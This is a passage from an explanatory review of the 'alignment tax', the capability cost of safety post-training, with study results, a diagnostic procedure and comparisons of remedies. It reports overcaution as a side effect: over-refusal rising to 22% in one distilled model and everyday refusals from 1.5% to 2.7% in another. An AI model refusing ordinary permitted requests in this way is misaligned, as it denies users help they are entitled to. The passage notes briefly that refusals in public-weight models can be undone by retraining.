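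The paper slightly overstates its result when it describes the tax as effectively eliminated. The 7B model's average obscures a fall from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gains on other tests made up for less than half of that fall. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on the knowledge test MMLU. Over-refusal, which capability tests don't measure, also rose from under 5% to 22% for a distilled model, even with harmless examples in the training mix.

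### When alignment data costs nothing

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which found no loss of capability. The study used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for grading the answer.

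They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One model's reinforcement learning used 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard data, while the baseline's used only standard data. The model trained on the conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. Its capability scores also rose.

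| Test | Baseline | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 |

The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions, though the other two gains could be. It is less clear why conversations about fairness and caution would improve software engineering. Some of the gain may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

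The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative alignment and health evaluations improved significantly. The trait data had a small downside, as refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The baseline in this study was also a post-trained model, and the researchers didn't compare either model with a base model. The result therefore shows that a developer can give a twentieth of the training mix to beneficial behaviour without reducing the model's capability, but it doesn't show whether post-training as a whole reduces capability.

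It is also compatible with the losses Huang and colleagues found, because they trained their models on safety data alone, whereas OpenAI kept training on ordinary tasks throughout. Adding alignment data even earlier also seems to do little harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the pretraining data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the alignment tax depends on how developers train and test a model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one means less of the other.

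### A procedure for telling loss from suppression

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a checklist for finding out why an assistant fails a task it should be able to do. It uses "catastrophic forgetting" when training has erased an ability and "alignment tax" when training has suppressed one, although most papers use "alignment tax" for any fall in scores. The procedure below extends that checklist with repeated sampling and retraining.

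1. Run the base model on the failed task, with a prompt that suits it. If the base model fails too, there is no evidence that post-training caused the failure. If it succeeds, the ability existed before post-training, which has either removed or suppressed it.
2. Give the assistant a few worked examples or a different prompt. If it now succeeds, the ability was suppressed. If it still fails, the result is inconclusive, because the right prompt may exist and nobody has found it.
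3. Draw many samples. A single sound solution shows that the assistant can still produce one. If every attempt fails, the ability is either gone or very rare.
4. Retrain the assistant briefly on similar tasks, and give the same training to a comparable model that never had the ability. If the assistant learns much faster, it had kept part of what it needed. If both learn at the same speed, the ability was probably gone.

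The *Guide* skips the later tests and diagnoses forgetting if the base model succeeds and the trained model fails completely. But a model that has learned to refuse a type of question, or to answer it in one line, will also fail completely, so the later tests are still necessary.

Worked examples can teach a model the task as well as reveal an ability it already had. Examples that show the form of the answer but not how to find it are safer. A model that never had the ability is again a good control.

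The number of attempts limits what repeated sampling can rule out. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p ≈ 3/n. After 128 failures in a row, a researcher can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 2.3%, but ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000.

The *Guide* also suggests measuring perplexity (e raised to the model's average loss per token) on pretraining text, and concludes that the knowledge is intact if perplexity hasn't changed. This is a weak test for a particular skill, because a model could lose the ability to write proofs without much change in its average loss over billions of words. A more direct test is to measure the probability the assistant assigns to a correct solution written by the base model.

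Several of the losses described earlier look like suppression by these standards, though others may not be. Brief recognition training restored the ability to follow both sides of a question, and a simple linear map recovered much of the base model's calibration. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews studies that trace refusals to small, identifiable components in some models, which suggests that training can change refusals while leaving most knowledge intact. But the survey cautions that this evidence doesn't show that post-training affects only style or always leaves the mechanisms of reasoning unchanged.

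### Do base models overtake trained ones?

Repeated sampling is also central to a dispute about verifiable-reward training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better when k was small, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, though the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

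In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Both could happen if, for example, a model solved one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, and training raised the first rate to 90% but lowered the second to 0.1%.

| | Average success on one attempt | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
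| After training | 45% | 61% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but it now almost never solves the harder problem, though it still can. A fall in pass@256 is therefore evidence that some solutions have become rarer, but it doesn't show that training has erased them.

A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

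Less varied output explains only part of the gap. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy on a single attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty should keep the model close to its base.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve. In support, they found that a base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They also found that one method, distillation (SFT on a stronger model's reasoning), did widen the range of solvable problems.

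*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a reply from June 2026, uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. For Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's scores.

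The reply shows that the limit isn't fixed, but it contradicts the earlier result less directly than its title suggests. The new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model can supply them. It is still unclear whether much more reinforcement learning could pass the limit without a teacher. Yue and colleagues left that question to later work, and their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and training methods from early 2025.

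### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse questions about a subject leaves most of its knowledge of that subject in place. A developer who doesn't want the model to have the knowledge can instead leave it out of the training data.

The two approaches should give different results in the procedure above. If a model refuses to write an attack, a new prompt or a little retraining may bring the ability back. If its training data didn't cover a technique, a prompt can't recover it, and retraining has to teach it from scratch. This difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain them.

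Filtering should work best on knowledge that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data. A model that is good at programming in general might still devise an attack that doesn't appear in that data.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and others removed documents from the pretraining data if a language model gave certain harmful phrases a high probability of following them. Models trained on the filtered data wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language in general.

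### Comparing the remedies

Developers who want to avoid an accidental loss can mix in general data, change the updates or choose the preference data more carefully.

Mixing in general data is the oldest remedy for forgetting and the easiest to understand, since the model keeps training on what it might otherwise forget. However, it takes extra computing power and may dilute the safety training.

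Gradient projection changes the updates instead. Let g_safe be the gradient of the safety loss and g_gen the gradient of the loss on some general task. A training step with learning rate η changes the general loss by approximately

−η × (g_safe · g_gen)

If the dot product is negative, the step makes the model worse at the general task. SAVeR² then subtracts the conflicting part:

corrected g_safe = g_safe − [(g_safe · g_gen) / ‖g_gen‖²] × g_gen

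For example, if g_gen is (0, 1) and g_safe is (3, −1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0), which still improves safety and leaves the general loss unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a similar method but protect several abilities at once, with a separate gradient for each. They remove the shared part even when the dot product is positive, which discards updates that would have helped the general task.

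They compared the remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with safety training by SFT and then DPO. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | Safety (StrongReject) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 73.50 |
| Safety data alone | 95.53 | 51.94 | 0.53 | 72.14 |
| With general data | 73.16 | 56.93 | 3.49 | 70.86 |
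| With weight averaging | 73.44 | 60.44 | 1.62 | 72.93 |
| With gradient projection | 97.14 | 63.96 | 3.03 | 70.64 |

Projection kept nearly all of the model's instruction following without weakening its safety, though it had the lowest MMLU score of all. Mixing in general data gave up much of the safety gain. That may be due more to the particular mixture than to the method, since the mixture had equal numbers of safety and general examples. The general examples were also preference data, not the pretraining text that had worked for InstructGPT.

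In a comparison of running times, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and data mixing 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection needs only 100 to 200 examples of each ability, but it protects only the abilities those examples represent. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only helpfulness examples with DPO, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.94. Adding truthfulness examples kept it at 3.35. The formula is also accurate only for small steps, so the protected gradients need regular updating.

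Developers can combine the two remedies, general data and projection, as SAVeR² does. Removing the general data lowered the 7B model's score from 93.06 to 90.60 on a mathematics test and from 33.73 to 30.13 on LiveCodeBench. Removing projection instead lowered the scores to 90.60 and 32.53. Both remedies seem to help, though differences this small are uncertain on small tests.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, look for the comparisons that reduce general capability. They sorted a preference dataset into five equal groups by how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already favoured one answer, and trained a model with DPO on each group. General capability fell by 0.08 points in the group with the weakest preferences and by 3.48 in the group with the strongest. Further training teaches the model little if it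 already prefers the answer the dataset marks as better, while reversing a strong preference for the other answer takes a large change. Capability also fell more when the paired answers had very different lengths, by 2.19 points against 0.38 for the pairs closest in length.

The BALIGN method scores each pair on these two features and on how much its vocabulary overlaps with general tasks, then keeps the 5% with the lowest risk. The table shows Llama's results on harmlessness comparisons. The gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

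| Training data | General capability lost | Preference accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in lost capability came from using less data, since training on a random 5% of the pairs caused almost as little loss as training on the selected pairs. Careful selection mattered more for what the model learned. The method takes little compute, because scoring the pairs requires at most one pass through the starting model. However, preference accuracy measures only how a model ranks existing answers, so a developer would still need to check the answers it writes.
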